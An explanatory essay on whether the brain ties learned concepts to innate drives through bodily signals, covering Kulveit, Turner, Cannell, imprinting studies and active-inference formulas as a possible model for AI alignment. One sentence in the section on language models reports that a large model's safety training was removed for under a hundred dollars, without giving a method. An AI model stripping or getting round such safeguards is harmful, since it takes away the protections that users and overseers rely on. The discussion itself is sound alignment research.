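# Tying Learned World Models to Built-In Drives Through Bodily Signals: The Brain as a Template for AI Alignment

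## What does it mean to tie a learned world model to built-in drives?

People learn most of what they know after birth. No gene describes a supermarket or a winter coat. Yet people who grow up in very different places use what they know for much the same ends, such as being fed, warm, safe and in company. Something in the brain must therefore connect learned knowledge to these basic wants. According to one hypothesis, argued most explicitly by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, evolution made this connection by wiring the learning parts of the brain to older circuits that regulate the body. In this account, the brain builds its model of the world around signals that the genome already controlled.

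AI developers face a related problem called *alignment*, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. For example, an assistant told to remove conflicts from a calendar could delete every meeting, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. Designers cannot simply pick out the right concept inside the system and make it a goal, because the system learns its own concepts and nobody knows in advance where they will be represented. The genome also cannot specify where a brain's learned concepts will be, yet it seems to connect built-in drives to them, at least roughly, so alignment researchers are interested in how this works.

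### The vocabulary

A *world model* is a learned internal model that predicts what the senses will register next and what actions will lead to. People use one when they cross their own kitchen in the dark without hitting the table. A *drive* is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid certain states, which the genome specifies in an animal and a designer would have to specify in a machine. Thirst, for example, is a drive that babies are born with, but they have to learn that taps provide water. *Binding* is the link that makes learned concepts and plans depend on the signals of built-in drives, as when a tap draws the attention of someone who has not drunk all day.

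*Interoception* is the sensing of the body's internal state. People can feel some interoceptive signals, such as a pounding heart after climbing stairs. The review *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives blood pH as an example of a signal that never reaches awareness. Barrett and Simmons (2015), who treat interoception as a form of prediction, list heart rate, glucose, carbon dioxide, temperature and inflammation among the things the brain represents. Warmth and cold on the skin also count as interoceptive because of the nerve pathway that carries them.

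*Homeostasis* keeps bodily variables near their *set points*, or target values, by correcting deviations. For example, a person who overheats starts to sweat. *Allostasis* adjusts the body before a need arises. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game of dodgeball. Running and throwing take more blood flow than standing still, so heart rate and blood pressure have to rise. At rest, a reflex counters any rise in blood pressure by slowing the heart. If that reflex worked the same way during the game, the player's muscles would soon tire, so the brain has to adjust it.

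A *prediction error* is the difference between what the brain predicted and what the senses deliver. The lurch you feel when you step down for a stair that isn't there comes from a large prediction error. *Predictive processing* is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors, and *active inference* extends the theory to movement. In a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gave the example of someone who predicts that they will shortly be holding a cup of tea. If they aren't holding one, they can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit regards predictive processing as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and active inference as more disputed.

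The main rival explanation comes from *reinforcement learning*, which is learning from reward, as when a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, traces human motivation to rewards and other teaching signals from a mostly innate "steering subsystem", whereas Kulveit emphasizes bodily signals that the brain learns to predict.

Both explanations refer to the same few parts of the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, learns the world model, and the striatum beneath it learns which thoughts and actions tend to bring reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which change far less with experience, run innate reflexes and regulate functions such as hunger and breathing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory, describes them as a teacher inside the same brain as the learner. The insula, a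 fold of cortex, is the main hub for signals from the body, which reach it through the spinal cord, brainstem and thalamus.

### Where the idea comes from

Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, based at Charles University in Prague. An early form of the idea appears in his December 2018 forum post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. In its example, a person sees and recognises a lion, which sets off a response in the body. Chemicals enter the blood, and the brain senses the result as an emotional state. Kulveit guessed that genes use such bodily responses to feed something like a reward into the rest of the mind. He warned in the post that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience and might have made basic mistakes.

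Kulveit gave a fuller version in July 2022, in a comment on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner had argued that the genome cannot wire fear directly to the concept of death, because it cannot specify in advance where that concept will end up in a learned world model. Kulveit replied that it did not need to. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so genomes must have had ways of specifying goals long before there was a cortex. The obvious solution, in Kulveit's view, was to connect the new learning machinery to the old control systems.

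No paper is devoted to the hypothesis. The clearest statement of it is in the 2024 interview, where Kulveit called much of it a guess. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to large language models and mainly argues that they lack a fast loop between acting and perceiving the results. It does not discuss how a genome might give a brain its goals.

Anyone who wants to test the idea therefore has to piece it together from conversations. But much of its neuroscience comes from an established academic literature. Barrett and Simmons published an active-inference account of interoception three years before Kulveit's first post, and Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord (2025) build on the same tradition in *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* to explain why depression and diabetes so often occur together. Kulveit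 offered the mechanisms described in this literature as an answer to the alignment problem, using them to explain why learned minds end up caring about roughly what their genes required.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

Kulveit presents all this as a single story. It is easier to judge in pieces.

1. Circuits that regulate the body already encoded most of what evolution "wanted", meaning the states that helped ancestors to survive and reproduce.
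2. The variables of those circuits reach the learning brain as interoceptive input.
3. In learning to predict that input, the brain forms concepts that track it.
4. The expected values of some of these variables stay fixed whatever experience shows, so that deviations drive action.
5. AI designers could copy the arrangement.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

The first four use Kulveit's example of a sweater. Animals had to control their temperature long before humans wore clothes, and the human circuits that do this are old. They send signals to the part of the brain that learns, and the person feels these signals as warmth or chill. As the brain learns to predict those feelings, it picks up that wearing a thin shirt at ten degrees is usually followed by a chill and that wool tends to prevent one. Its concept of warm clothing is then partly about body temperature.

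On Kulveit's account, the brain can't simply learn to expect to be cold, because its expectation of normal body temperature does not update. (Active inference theorists call such an expectation a "fixed prior", a term Kulveit considers very unfortunate.) The brain's other expectations can change, so the person comes to believe that they will have a sweater or jacket on in this sort of weather. This belief works as a goal. It leads them to predict that they will pick one up on the way out, which they then do.

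The genome supplies a demand for warmth, but it doesn't have to specify anything about wool, doors or weather forecasts. Kulveit argues that DNA doesn't have room to specify a person's career, but probably has room to specify that an animal should seek food and mates, keep its body intact and, in a social species, perhaps seek status. The rest is learned, and learned preferences can be only distantly connected to the original drive. In the interview, Kulveit suggests that being able to buy a warm jacket in a shop may be one of many small reasons for preferring capitalism to socialism.

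It is unclear from the interview how much adults still depend on the bodily signal. Kulveit first says that the coupling to the old systems is needed basically for bootstrapping, after which the learned network follows sensible policies by itself. Later he says that the fixed priors are always in the back of the mind, so plans that violate them rarely come up. If adults no longer need the coupling, someone who lost the feeling of cold should keep taking the sweater out of habit. If they do still need it, the habit should weaken, or at least stop adapting to new circumstances.

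### How the chain could break

The least contentious part of the hypothesis is that old regulating circuits exist and still matter. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that mammals elaborated earlier circuits and added new ones, while many ancient spinal and brainstem circuits remained essential. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) outlines a hypothetical route from simple feedback loops to the varied actions of primates. But both works are about how brains control behaviour, and the hypothesis needs the stronger claim that the old circuits covered *most* of what mattered for survival and reproduction. That is easy to believe for temperature and hunger, but much less obvious for looking after a sick nephew.

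Even a complete set of old circuits might pass nothing useful to the cortex. A brainstem could, for example, keep blood acidity in range just by adjusting breathing. For at least some variables, though, the body does send signals to the brain, through hormones as well as nerves. Mehrhof and colleagues describe how the hormone leptin signals the amount of energy stored as fat, while ghrelin, which the body releases during fasting, promotes appetite. But in rodents both hormones also act directly on the brain's dopamine system, which is central to reward, so their effects fit Byrnes's explanation at least as well as Kulveit's.

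Even if the signals arrive, predicting them won't necessarily produce a concept of sweaters. Core body temperature changes slowly, so a learner that just repeated the last reading would be nearly right from one second to the next, with no model of the weather. Rich concepts help only if the brain has to predict further ahead or predict the changes. In *The neurobiology of interoception and affect*, Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist agree that interoception relies on prediction, as vision does, but they point out that cognitive science has no clear mechanistic model of how bodily signals turn into feelings comparable to what it has for vision.

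A brain could also understand its body perfectly and not care what happens to it. In their glossary, Sennesh and colleagues define prediction error as the gap between a measurement and the estimate of it, and *control error* as the gap between the measurement and a reference, the state that the regulator aims for. If someone's temperature has dropped to 36 degrees and their brain correctly predicted 36, the prediction error is zero. Against a reference of 37, the control error is one degree, and only the control error gives them a reason to fetch a sweater. If the prediction itself is fixed at 37, the two errors are equal, which is how a fixed expectation is supposed to make the brain act on what it knows.

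The body may not have such fixed points. Sennesh and colleagues doubt that homeostasis around a fixed set point copes well with demands that change from one situation to the next. The dodgeball player, for example, needs a different blood pressure during the game than afterwards. They add that many bodily quantities can drift within a range without provoking any response. The hypothesis could still hold, since a range or a moving target can also drive action, but "fixed" is too simple a description of what the genome would have to supply.

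The step from brains to AI can fail even if every earlier step holds. Turner's post lists as a logical possibility that the genome solves the problem in a way AI designers cannot replicate. This is a real concern here because evolution started with animals whose bodies already regulated themselves and added powerful learning later. Conversely, engineers might get such a design to work even if the human brain does something else, but they would lose the main reason to expect success.

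Developers of language models have so far built in the opposite order. Filan said in the interview that most of a language model's training at that time was pure text prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Kulveit agreed that a model fresh from text prediction has no real equivalent of fixed priors. Later training is meant to make some of its beliefs fixed, such as those about what a helpful assistant would say, but Kulveit compared this to raising a person with no fixed priors and then trying to patch them, and called the result "way more shallow". Filan added that removing the safety training from a very large model cost less than a hundred dollars in 2024. That would be surprising if the training had made anything like the demand for warmth fundamental to the model's behavior.

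## How can a genome give goals to a brain whose concepts it cannot foresee?

Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. They could write a goal that counts the trees in the system's world model, but they would have to write it before training, when the system has no concept of trees. Alex Turner used this example to open the 2022 post that prompted Kulveit's reply, and argued that the genome is in the same position as the engineers.

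### What the genome cannot reach

Turner's main human example is the fear of death. The concept of death probably forms in the cortex, which Turner thinks starts out with random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Turner therefore concludes that the genome can't build a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks about death. The same goes for thinking about one's family, noticing a swindle or recognising that somebody has higher status. Turner calls this problem *information inaccessibility*.

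Turner accepts that genes influence what people fear and love. The genome can attach built-in reactions to anything that has a fixed location. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces that reads those cells and triggers a reward. The argument is clearest for a random cortex but doesn't strictly need one. In Turner's picture, genes supply fairly simple detectors, rewards and learning rules, and people's values grow out of these as they learn.

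For AI alignment, Turner set out three possibilities, at least one of which has to be true:

1. There is a usable way to reach a learner's concepts without knowing beforehand where they will be, and the genome found it.
2. The genome found a way, but AI designers can't copy it.
3. The genome cannot directly reach the great majority of interesting human concepts.

Turner argued that the genome can't reach most concepts, and thought this would matter enormously for alignment if true. It would mean that people come to love their dogs and families without any circuit that identifies "dog" or "family", so engineers might also manage with crude ways of pointing to concepts. If the genome does have a way to reach these concepts and engineers can copy it, that is good news too. One commenter objected that both could be partly true, since the genome could reach some concepts through rough stand-ins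 and miss the rest. That is probably right, which makes the dispute about how many concepts the genome reaches, and which ones.

### Do concepts end up in predictable places?

Turner considered whether the genome could specify a connection to the place in the brain where a concept usually forms. This could work if brains that grow up in similar worlds arrange their concepts similarly, with edge detectors in one place, shape detectors in another and the concept of a person at some regular distance from both. Turner objected that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the connection would miss its target in their brains, and they should lose whatever concern for others it normally supplies. Since blind people do care about others, Turner inferred that the connection doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care.

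Brain scans of blind people don't support the premise that a genome cannot foresee the brain's concepts, at least for thinking about minds. *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe, 2009) reports that hearing stories about what somebody believed activated the same group of regions in adults blind from birth as in sighted adults, including the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. These regions responded less to stories about photographs or about sensations such as hunger. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes a similar pattern of responses in 17 blind and 114 sighted children and teenagers, though a weaker one in the blind group. Even a region that specialises in faces seems to stay in its usual location in blind people. *Sound-encoded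 faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual face area on the left side of the brain responded in blind people who were taught to recognise schematic faces that a device had turned into sound.

The combined evidence is less clear. In *Social cognition in the blind brain*, Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020) pooled 17 studies with 212 early-blind participants and concluded that blindness leaves the large-scale layout of the "social brain" mostly intact. But their formal test found no overlap between the blind and sighted groups, which they attributed to the small number of studies. When they analyzed both groups together, they found a consistent cluster in the right temporal lobe, but this can't show that each group uses that cluster.

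Blind children may also be slower to understand other people's beliefs. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues found that totally blind children aged seven to ten scored lower than sighted children on false-belief tasks. However, Turner's argument depends on caring about people, which is different from understanding what they believe.

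So the locations are more predictable than Turner assumed, and the argument from blindness is weak. But this predictability gives the genome only limited help, because a region that shows up on a brain scan contains millions of neurons. A connection from the whole region might signal that a person is thinking about somebody's mind, but it would hardly distinguish a daughter from a burglar. Turner's main argument still stands for concepts that specific.

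Turner also estimated probabilities, which are best read as a record of personal confidence. In the original post, Turner put the chance that evolution had built a circuit to detect thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the figure to about 8%, though it was now the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events. In late August 2022 Turner lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and the psychologist Daniel Lehrman answered that it developed from movements the chick had already made inside the egg. It's hard to see why that should change the estimate much, since genes can still reliably produce a behaviour that develops in the egg.

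### Predicting a signal whose address is known

On Kulveit's account, the genome only has to give the learner signals from the body to predict. The genome controls where those signals arrive, and as the learner gets better at predicting them, it will link its own concepts to them, wherever those concepts are.

Kulveit gives no equations, but a textbook learning rule shows how this could work. Let *s* be a bodily signal such as pain, and let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the activity of neurons in the cortex. A predictor adds up their activity, giving each neuron *i* a weight *w*ᵢ:

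*p* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

After each moment it compares its prediction *p* with the actual signal and adjusts every weight:

change in *w*ᵢ = rate × (*s* − *p*) × *h*ᵢ

Suppose neuron 412 responds to wasps in Anna's brain, and neuron 87 does in Ben's. Both people start with all their weights at zero, and each is stung three times, with *s* = 1 for a sting and a learning rate of 0.5. If no other neuron is active, the weight on Anna's neuron 412 rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and so does the weight on Ben's neuron 87. The rule contains no reference to wasps or to any particular neuron, yet in both brains the sight of a wasp now produces a strong prediction of pain. If imagining a wasp activates the same neuron, it will also produce that prediction.

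Real concepts are spread over many neurons, and brains may well use a different rule. But any rule that strengthens whatever helped the prediction avoids the address problem in the same way. The predictor's output also has a fixed location, so the genome can connect it to built-in responses such as flinching. Byrnes's theory uses a similar device, the "thought assessor", a learned circuit that predicts one steering signal. In a later comment on Turner's post, Kulveit wrote that the brain's higher-level models are "bound by default" because they learn partly by predicting signals from the body.

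This works only if the bodily signals already carry the right information. Kulveit argued that they do, based on how much genomes could do before brains existed. He cited the behaviour of brainless organisms and the growth of a single cell into an elephant, whose enormous number of cells reliably form one body. This is a fair argument that genes can encode complicated targets, but targets for body parts, such as the shape of a leg, don't help with choosing friends.

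### The armed stranger

As evidence for the link, Kulveit said anyone could check that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old bodily circuits for fear and fighting. On his account, the brain has learned this connection and plans actions that avoid such situations.

Turner agreed that the post should have discussed the older control circuits, but asked whether anyone knew that they worked this way. Turner expected that they did to some extent, and wanted evidence that the genome has meaningful access to abstract concepts.

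The armed stranger example is weak evidence. It shows that some path leads from a learned concept to an old bodily response, but Turner had denied only that the genome could set up such a path in advance. A path that forms through learning is compatible with that claim. The example also fits the rival explanation, since someone who had learned to fear weapons through punishment and reward would have the same racing heart. Turner made much the same point to another commenter, saying that a physiological response seems no more likely if the genome has solved the problem than if it hasn't.

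Kulveit had claimed that bodily signals let the genome point to sex or love for family relatively easily. Turner also didn't see how they would help with love for family, but added that family isn't very inaccessible to begin with, because relatives are usually close enough to see, hear and smell. For an infant, a parent predicts warmth, milk and relief from distress, so Kulveit's rule could plausibly pick out the parent. It is less obvious what signal would pick out a brother who lives abroad, and the answer depends on the evidence about social drives.

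Death is harder still, because nobody can learn from experience to predict what their own death feels like. According to Asterisk, the steering subsystem doesn't simply reward survival or reproduction because that signal would come far too late to teach the animal anything. Kulveit's route can attach fear to things that often come before death, such as injury and suffocation, and that may be enough. Another participant in the discussion argued that people can work out that death is bad from the other things they want, just as they would object to having an arm turned into a balloon animal although evolution never prepared them for it. Small children often have to learn that death isn't a long sleep, which suggests that the fear doesn't begin as soon as they have the concept.

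Some of the disagreement is about words. Kulveit found it unclear whether his mechanism should count as "direct" or "indirect" access, and Ngo complained that what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. The substantive disagreement is about reliability, since Turner doubts that such mechanisms work far beyond the senses, while Kulveit thinks they cover most of what evolution needed.

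### A crude detector that trains a better one

In the same discussion, Jacob Cannell proposed a third answer, which he called *proxy matching*. The genome builds a simple detector, the proxy, which responds to roughly the right thing. During a critical period early in life, the proxy is active at the same times as a learned circuit that represents the target properly. The brain uses this correlation to find the learned circuit, connects it to the built-in response and lets it gradually take over from the proxy. The proxy can be very crude because it only has to distinguish the target from the alternatives that a young animal is likely to meet, and only until the handover is complete.

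Another commenter described a toy version in which the genome stores a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has formed, searches for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. Although nobody thinks genes store pictures of trees, the example shows that a few instances can identify a concept without a definition of it or its location in the brain. Turner replied that such schemes, like many alignment ideas, sound plausible until somebody tries them.

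Cannell's proxy matching is close to Kulveit's idea, since both use a signal whose location the genome can specify to find a learned concept whose location it can't. In Kulveit's version, the signal comes from the body and could keep correcting the learner for life. In Cannell's, the signal can come from the eyes or ears, and the learned circuit eventually works without it.

### What a chick takes for its mother

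In *filial imprinting*, a newly hatched chick or gosling learns to recognise its mother by seeing her, and then follows her. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes how Lorenz's goslings, hatched in an incubator, attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw, which was Lorenz's boots. Chicks will also imprint on coloured boxes, cylinders and balls. The genome evidently doesn't contain a description of the mother, or even restrict imprinting to birds.

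However, chicks have preferences before they have seen anything. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks approached patterns that moved like an animal, and a walking cat, a potential predator, worked as well as a hen. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that chicks also prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to a box covered in scrambled pieces of one.

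The clearest evidence that the detector and the learner are separate comes from brain damage. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments on the IMM, a part of the chick's forebrain that stores what the chick has learned about the object. When researchers destroyed the IMM, chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box lost their preference, but chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl kept some of theirs. Something outside the IMM was drawing them to the fowl without any memory of it. Researchers then showed chicks pieces of the stuffed bird in various arrangements and found that the head and neck mattered. Later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth, and a stuffed duck or polecat also attracts chicks.

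The detector also accepts polecats, but a newly hatched chick is normally next to a hen, so a rough preference for things that have faces and move like animals will usually lead it to her. The chick then learns to recognise her, and learning also helps it to treat her as one object. After about 15 minutes with a coloured object, chicks will press a pedal to see a slightly different one, and after an hour they choose the familiar one again. McCabe suggests that this brief preference for novelty gets them to look at their mother from several sides. Chicks that see two views in quick succession are also slower to learn to tell them apart, as if they had grouped the two together.

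One computer model that McCabe describes shows how this could get around Turner's problem. It has units that respond to features such as colour and shape, a middle layer of recognition units, and an output that makes the chick approach. The recognition units' activity fluctuates at random, and whichever unit is most active when the mother first appears captures the input. Connections then strengthen between units that are active together. Nobody can predict which unit will come to represent the mother, but that unit ends up connected to the approach output, whose location is fixed. A separate path runs directly from the feature units to the output, so an innate preference can work without recognition.

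Chicks don't fit Cannell's description exactly. In his account, the learned circuit replaces the innate one, and a chick that has finished learning will follow only its actual parents or a very good imitation. But in the lesion experiments, the innate preference remained after imprinting. The learned preference can also change. Chicks that imprinted on a green or blue ball and then spent a long time with one of the other color came to prefer the second ball, although the first preference tended to return later. It also isn't clear that the innate detector trains the learned circuit in any strict sense. It may just make the chick approach the hen and look at her, after which ordinary learning by exposure is enough.

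### How far beyond the senses?

Turner replied that imprinting doesn't depend on inaccessible information. The eye registers movement, faces and size at known locations, and the post had said from the start that the genome can use those. That is still correct, though later experiments show that sensory detectors can be surprisingly specific. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that female chicks with no visual experience prefer a display of two hens facing each other to one of two hens back to back. Males showed no preference. A built-in detector can thus respond to how two animals are positioned relative to each other, and can differ by sex. Such preferences have limits, as the title of *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* indicates.

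Turner's reply covers the cue, but what the animal learns from the cue can be more abstract. McCabe describes ducklings that spent about half an hour with a moving object made of two parts, which matched for some ducklings and differed for others. Given a choice between two new objects, ducklings that had seen matching parts tended to prefer the object whose parts matched, and the others tended to prefer the one whose parts differed. The first group had become attached to something like "sameness", which no cell in the eye detects. Kulveit and Cannell both need this sort of step, from a cue that the genome can specify to a concept that it can't. But this step is small, and it took place in a laboratory where the experimenters controlled everything the ducklings saw.

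When Turner questioned its reliability, Cannell conceded that proxy matching is only reasonably reliable, and only if the early environment is normal enough. Kulveit's mechanism has the same weakness. A learner that predicts a bodily signal will connect that signal to whatever tends to come before it, and in an unusual childhood that may be the wrong thing. One advantage over imprinting is that a bodily signal can keep correcting mistakes if it keeps arriving, as when a person who has wrongly learned that a food is safe gets another stomach ache.

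Kulveit's reply therefore shows that Turner's conclusion does not follow from the premise. Signals that the genome controls can influence concepts even if the genome cannot predict where in the brain they will form. How well this works should depend on the concept. Food, warmth and injury produce strong, prompt bodily signals, which give a learner plenty of feedback.

Finding a proxy for being cheated is much harder. Turner considered bodily anger but rejected it as implausible. Something must already have recognised the cheating to make the person angry. A child could start from a cruder trigger, such as losing a toy it was holding, and learn to predict the anger that follows. But then "someone cheated me" would be just one of several things that predict anger, along with bad luck and broken machinery. People do get angry at vending machines, and Cannell counts anger at inanimate objects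 as a sign that the original detector was crude.

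## How can a prediction about the body act as a goal?

In Kulveit's hypothesis, some predictions about the body must stay fixed when the senses contradict them, so that the brain acts to make them true. A formula from active inference shows how this could work.

### A belief between two pulls

Suppose a brain is estimating the temperature of its own body. It has a reading from its sensors, *o*, and a value that it expected before the reading arrived, *m*, which statisticians call the *prior*. Its estimate is μ. The formula measures how badly the estimate fits the reading and the prior together:

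*F* = ½[πₒ(*o* − μ)² + πₚ(μ − *m*)²]

*F* is the *free energy*, a statistical quantity distinct from the free energy of physics. The weights πₒ and πₚ are *precisions*, each equal to one divided by a variance, so a sensor whose readings scatter widely has a low precision and counts for less. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) derive formulas of this kind from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence with prior expectations. Both derivations assume that errors follow a bell curve.

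The best estimate is the μ that makes *F* smallest. At that point the slope of *F* is zero:

πₚ(μ − *m*) − πₒ(*o* − μ) = 0

Solving for μ gives an average of the reading and the prior, weighted by their precisions:

μ = (πₒ*o* + πₚ*m*) / (πₒ + πₚ)

Let the prior be 37 °C, the reading 36 °C and πₒ equal to 1. If πₚ is 9, the best estimate is (36 + 9 × 37) / 10, or 36.9. The estimate is still 0.9 degrees above the reading, and *F* is 0.45. No other estimate would make *F* smaller, so the only way to reduce it is to change the reading. Shivering or putting on a coat can raise it. When the reading reaches 37, the estimate is also 37 and *F* is zero.

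If πₚ is only 1/9, the best estimate drops to 36.1. This is only 0.1 degrees above the sensed temperature, so the push towards action is nine times weaker. An animal with nothing else to do might still warm itself up eventually, but hunger or tiredness could easily outweigh the push.

Ignoring the sensor is no better. If πₒ is close to zero, the estimate stays near 37 whatever the reading. But the push towards action is πₒ times the gap, so it almost disappears, and the animal would freeze while believing it was warm.

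Buckley and colleagues built a simulated agent that works this way. It is placed on a line where the temperature falls with distance from a heat source. It starts at a temperature of 20, but its built-in model of the world has temperatures drifting towards 4. At first the agent cannot move. If it gives far more weight to its sensory input than to its model, it estimates the temperature correctly. If it weights both equally, its estimate settles somewhere between 20 and 4. Once it can move, it travels away from the source until it senses a temperature of 4, and its estimate then matches its sensory input.

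One odd consequence is that a belief biased towards the goal is wrong. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a simulated controller that moved a block to its target even though its estimates of the block's position and speed were very inaccurate. Such errors may be fine for a controller, but a shivering person doesn't usually think they are almost warm.

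### What makes a prior fixed

Ordinary priors change with experience. In Bogacz's tutorial, a simple animal judges the size of food items from the light they reflect. After each item, the animal moves its expected size a little towards its latest estimate, until the expected size matches the average size of the food it has seen.

The same rule would fail for body temperature. With a prior of 37 and a reading stuck at 36, the first estimate would be 36.9, so the prior would move slightly towards 36.9. The next estimate would be slightly lower, and so on until the prior reached 36, leaving no error to correct. A high precision would slow this down but not prevent it. Kulveit's "fixed prior" therefore has to be a value that experience cannot move at all.

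The confidence in that value needs protection too. The animal in Bogacz's example also learns how widely food sizes vary around its prior. If an animal applied this rule to its temperature and was often cold, it would learn that 37 was unreliable, and its confidence πₚ would fall even if *m* stayed at 37. The genome would have to fix both numbers, or at least keep them within limits.

### From reflexes to plans

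Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, propose how a prediction error could produce action. In their account, the brain moves the body by sending the spinal cord a prediction of the signals from stretch sensors in the muscles. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction. They suggest that organs work similarly, with a prediction about blood pressure or blood sugar serving as the set point of a reflex. When someone blushes with embarrassment, for example, the brain predicts the bodily effects of blushing and a reflex widens the blood vessels.

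The genome can build reflexes like these because the direction of the correction is always the same. Shivering, for example, warms the body in every environment. But when blood sugar is low, the body can release stored glucose or the person can cook a meal. Seth and Friston suggest that the choice depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to an error. If the brain gives less weight to the low-level error, the reflex is suppressed and the person goes to the kitchen. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes strategies ranging from sweating to buying an umbrella.

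No reflex buys umbrellas, so the brain must compare possible futures. Active inference does this with *expected free energy*, a score for each plan that should be as low as possible. It has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the plan's probable outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how poorly the resulting observations would reveal the true state of things, which gives the agent a reason to check a thermometer it can read rather than one it can't.

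Suppose someone about to take a long winter walk predicts a body temperature of 36.9 with a sweater and 36 without one. Both plans are equally ambiguous. If the predicted and preferred temperatures have bell curves of the same width, with a precision of 9, the risk is ½ × 9 × (predicted − preferred)². With a preferred temperature of 37, the risk is 0.045 with the sweater and 4.5 without it, so the person takes the sweater. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes a simulation in which an agent chooses actions in the same way, by comparing the body temperature it anticipates with a preferred value.

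Adding planning to the model avoids the simpler version's odd consequence, because a person can know they are cold now and still prefer to be warm later. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit described the step from preference to action as a question: given that I will be holding a cup of tea, what are my muscles most likely to be doing? The brain assumes the desired outcome and works out which movements would lead to it. The outcome is a "prediction" only in a technical sense, since the person may think it quite unlikely that any tea is left.

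### When the target moves

*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* points out that blood oxygen has to stay within tight limits in any situation. The dodgeball player's blood pressure, however, needs a target that changes. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* allows for this by treating allostasis as a change in the prior beliefs that act as set points. In the formula, *m* would have one value on the sofa and another during the game.

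Something then has to set *m*. It could be a prediction from a higher level of the brain, but something would still have to determine which value that level predicts. If experience could revise every level, the whole system could learn to expect a failing body. The hypothesis therefore requires something fixed that ultimately determines *m*, even if it isn't a number like 37.

Sennesh and colleagues propose that the brain's objective is to run the body efficiently. They distinguish resources that the body keeps fairly stable, such as blood glucose and oxygen, from the processes that speed up or slow down to keep them stable. In their account, blood pressure is one of these processes and has no set point.

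Sennesh and colleagues' account of blood sugar shows how regulation could work without a target number. The hormone glucagon raises glucose and insulin lowers it. In the mathematical model they draw on, glucagon responds most strongly to changes in glucose around 3.01 millimoles per litre, and insulin around 8.6. Glucose can drift between those values. Making and releasing glucagon takes energy that the body could have used in the game, so a player does better to eat in time than to rely on the hormone. The genome would only need to specify how the hormones respond and make wasted energy count as a penalty.

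This fits the body better than a list of set points, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Researchers can test a set point by cooling an animal and seeing whether it defends a body temperature of 37 degrees, but almost any behaviour can look efficient afterwards unless they have measured the resources it uses. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* favours the active-inference reading of allostasis, yet acknowledges that allostasis and active inference are not yet formally the same. Showing that they are would require specifying the model, errors and precisions that the body actually uses.

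### Emotion as a guess about the body

Someone's heart may pound because they ran upstairs or because they heard footsteps behind them in an empty street. According to Seth and Friston, the content of an emotion depends on what the brain infers caused such signals. This extends the older James–Lange theory that people feel afraid because they perceive changes in their bodies. Seth and Friston add that the brain's predictions also alter the heartbeat, and the altered heartbeat then revises the predictions.

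Seth and Friston treat emotion as an attribute of any representation that generates predictions about the body. The thought of an exam could therefore frighten a student whose brain had learned to predict a racing heart from that thought. This account would give Kulveit's hypothesis a way to connect feelings to learned concepts.

Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had directly observed interoceptive predictions or prediction errors, and that their case rested mainly on the assumption that the brain handles the body as it handles the outside world. To test this, they proposed looking for separate prediction and error signals in different layers of the cortex, and using natural variation in the heartbeat to track the errors.

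A recent attempt at validation does little to fill the gap. In *Integrative Model for Interoception and Exteroception*, Balar and Kapila (2025) calculated how much weight people gave to bodily signals compared with external ones. The weight was 0.89 for people with an anxiety disorder and 0.41 for healthy people attending to something they could see. But they computed these weights from other researchers' published results, treating the size of a brain response as if it were a precision. For a third study, they had to assume the external value. The weights show that the model can describe the results, which is much easier than predicting them.

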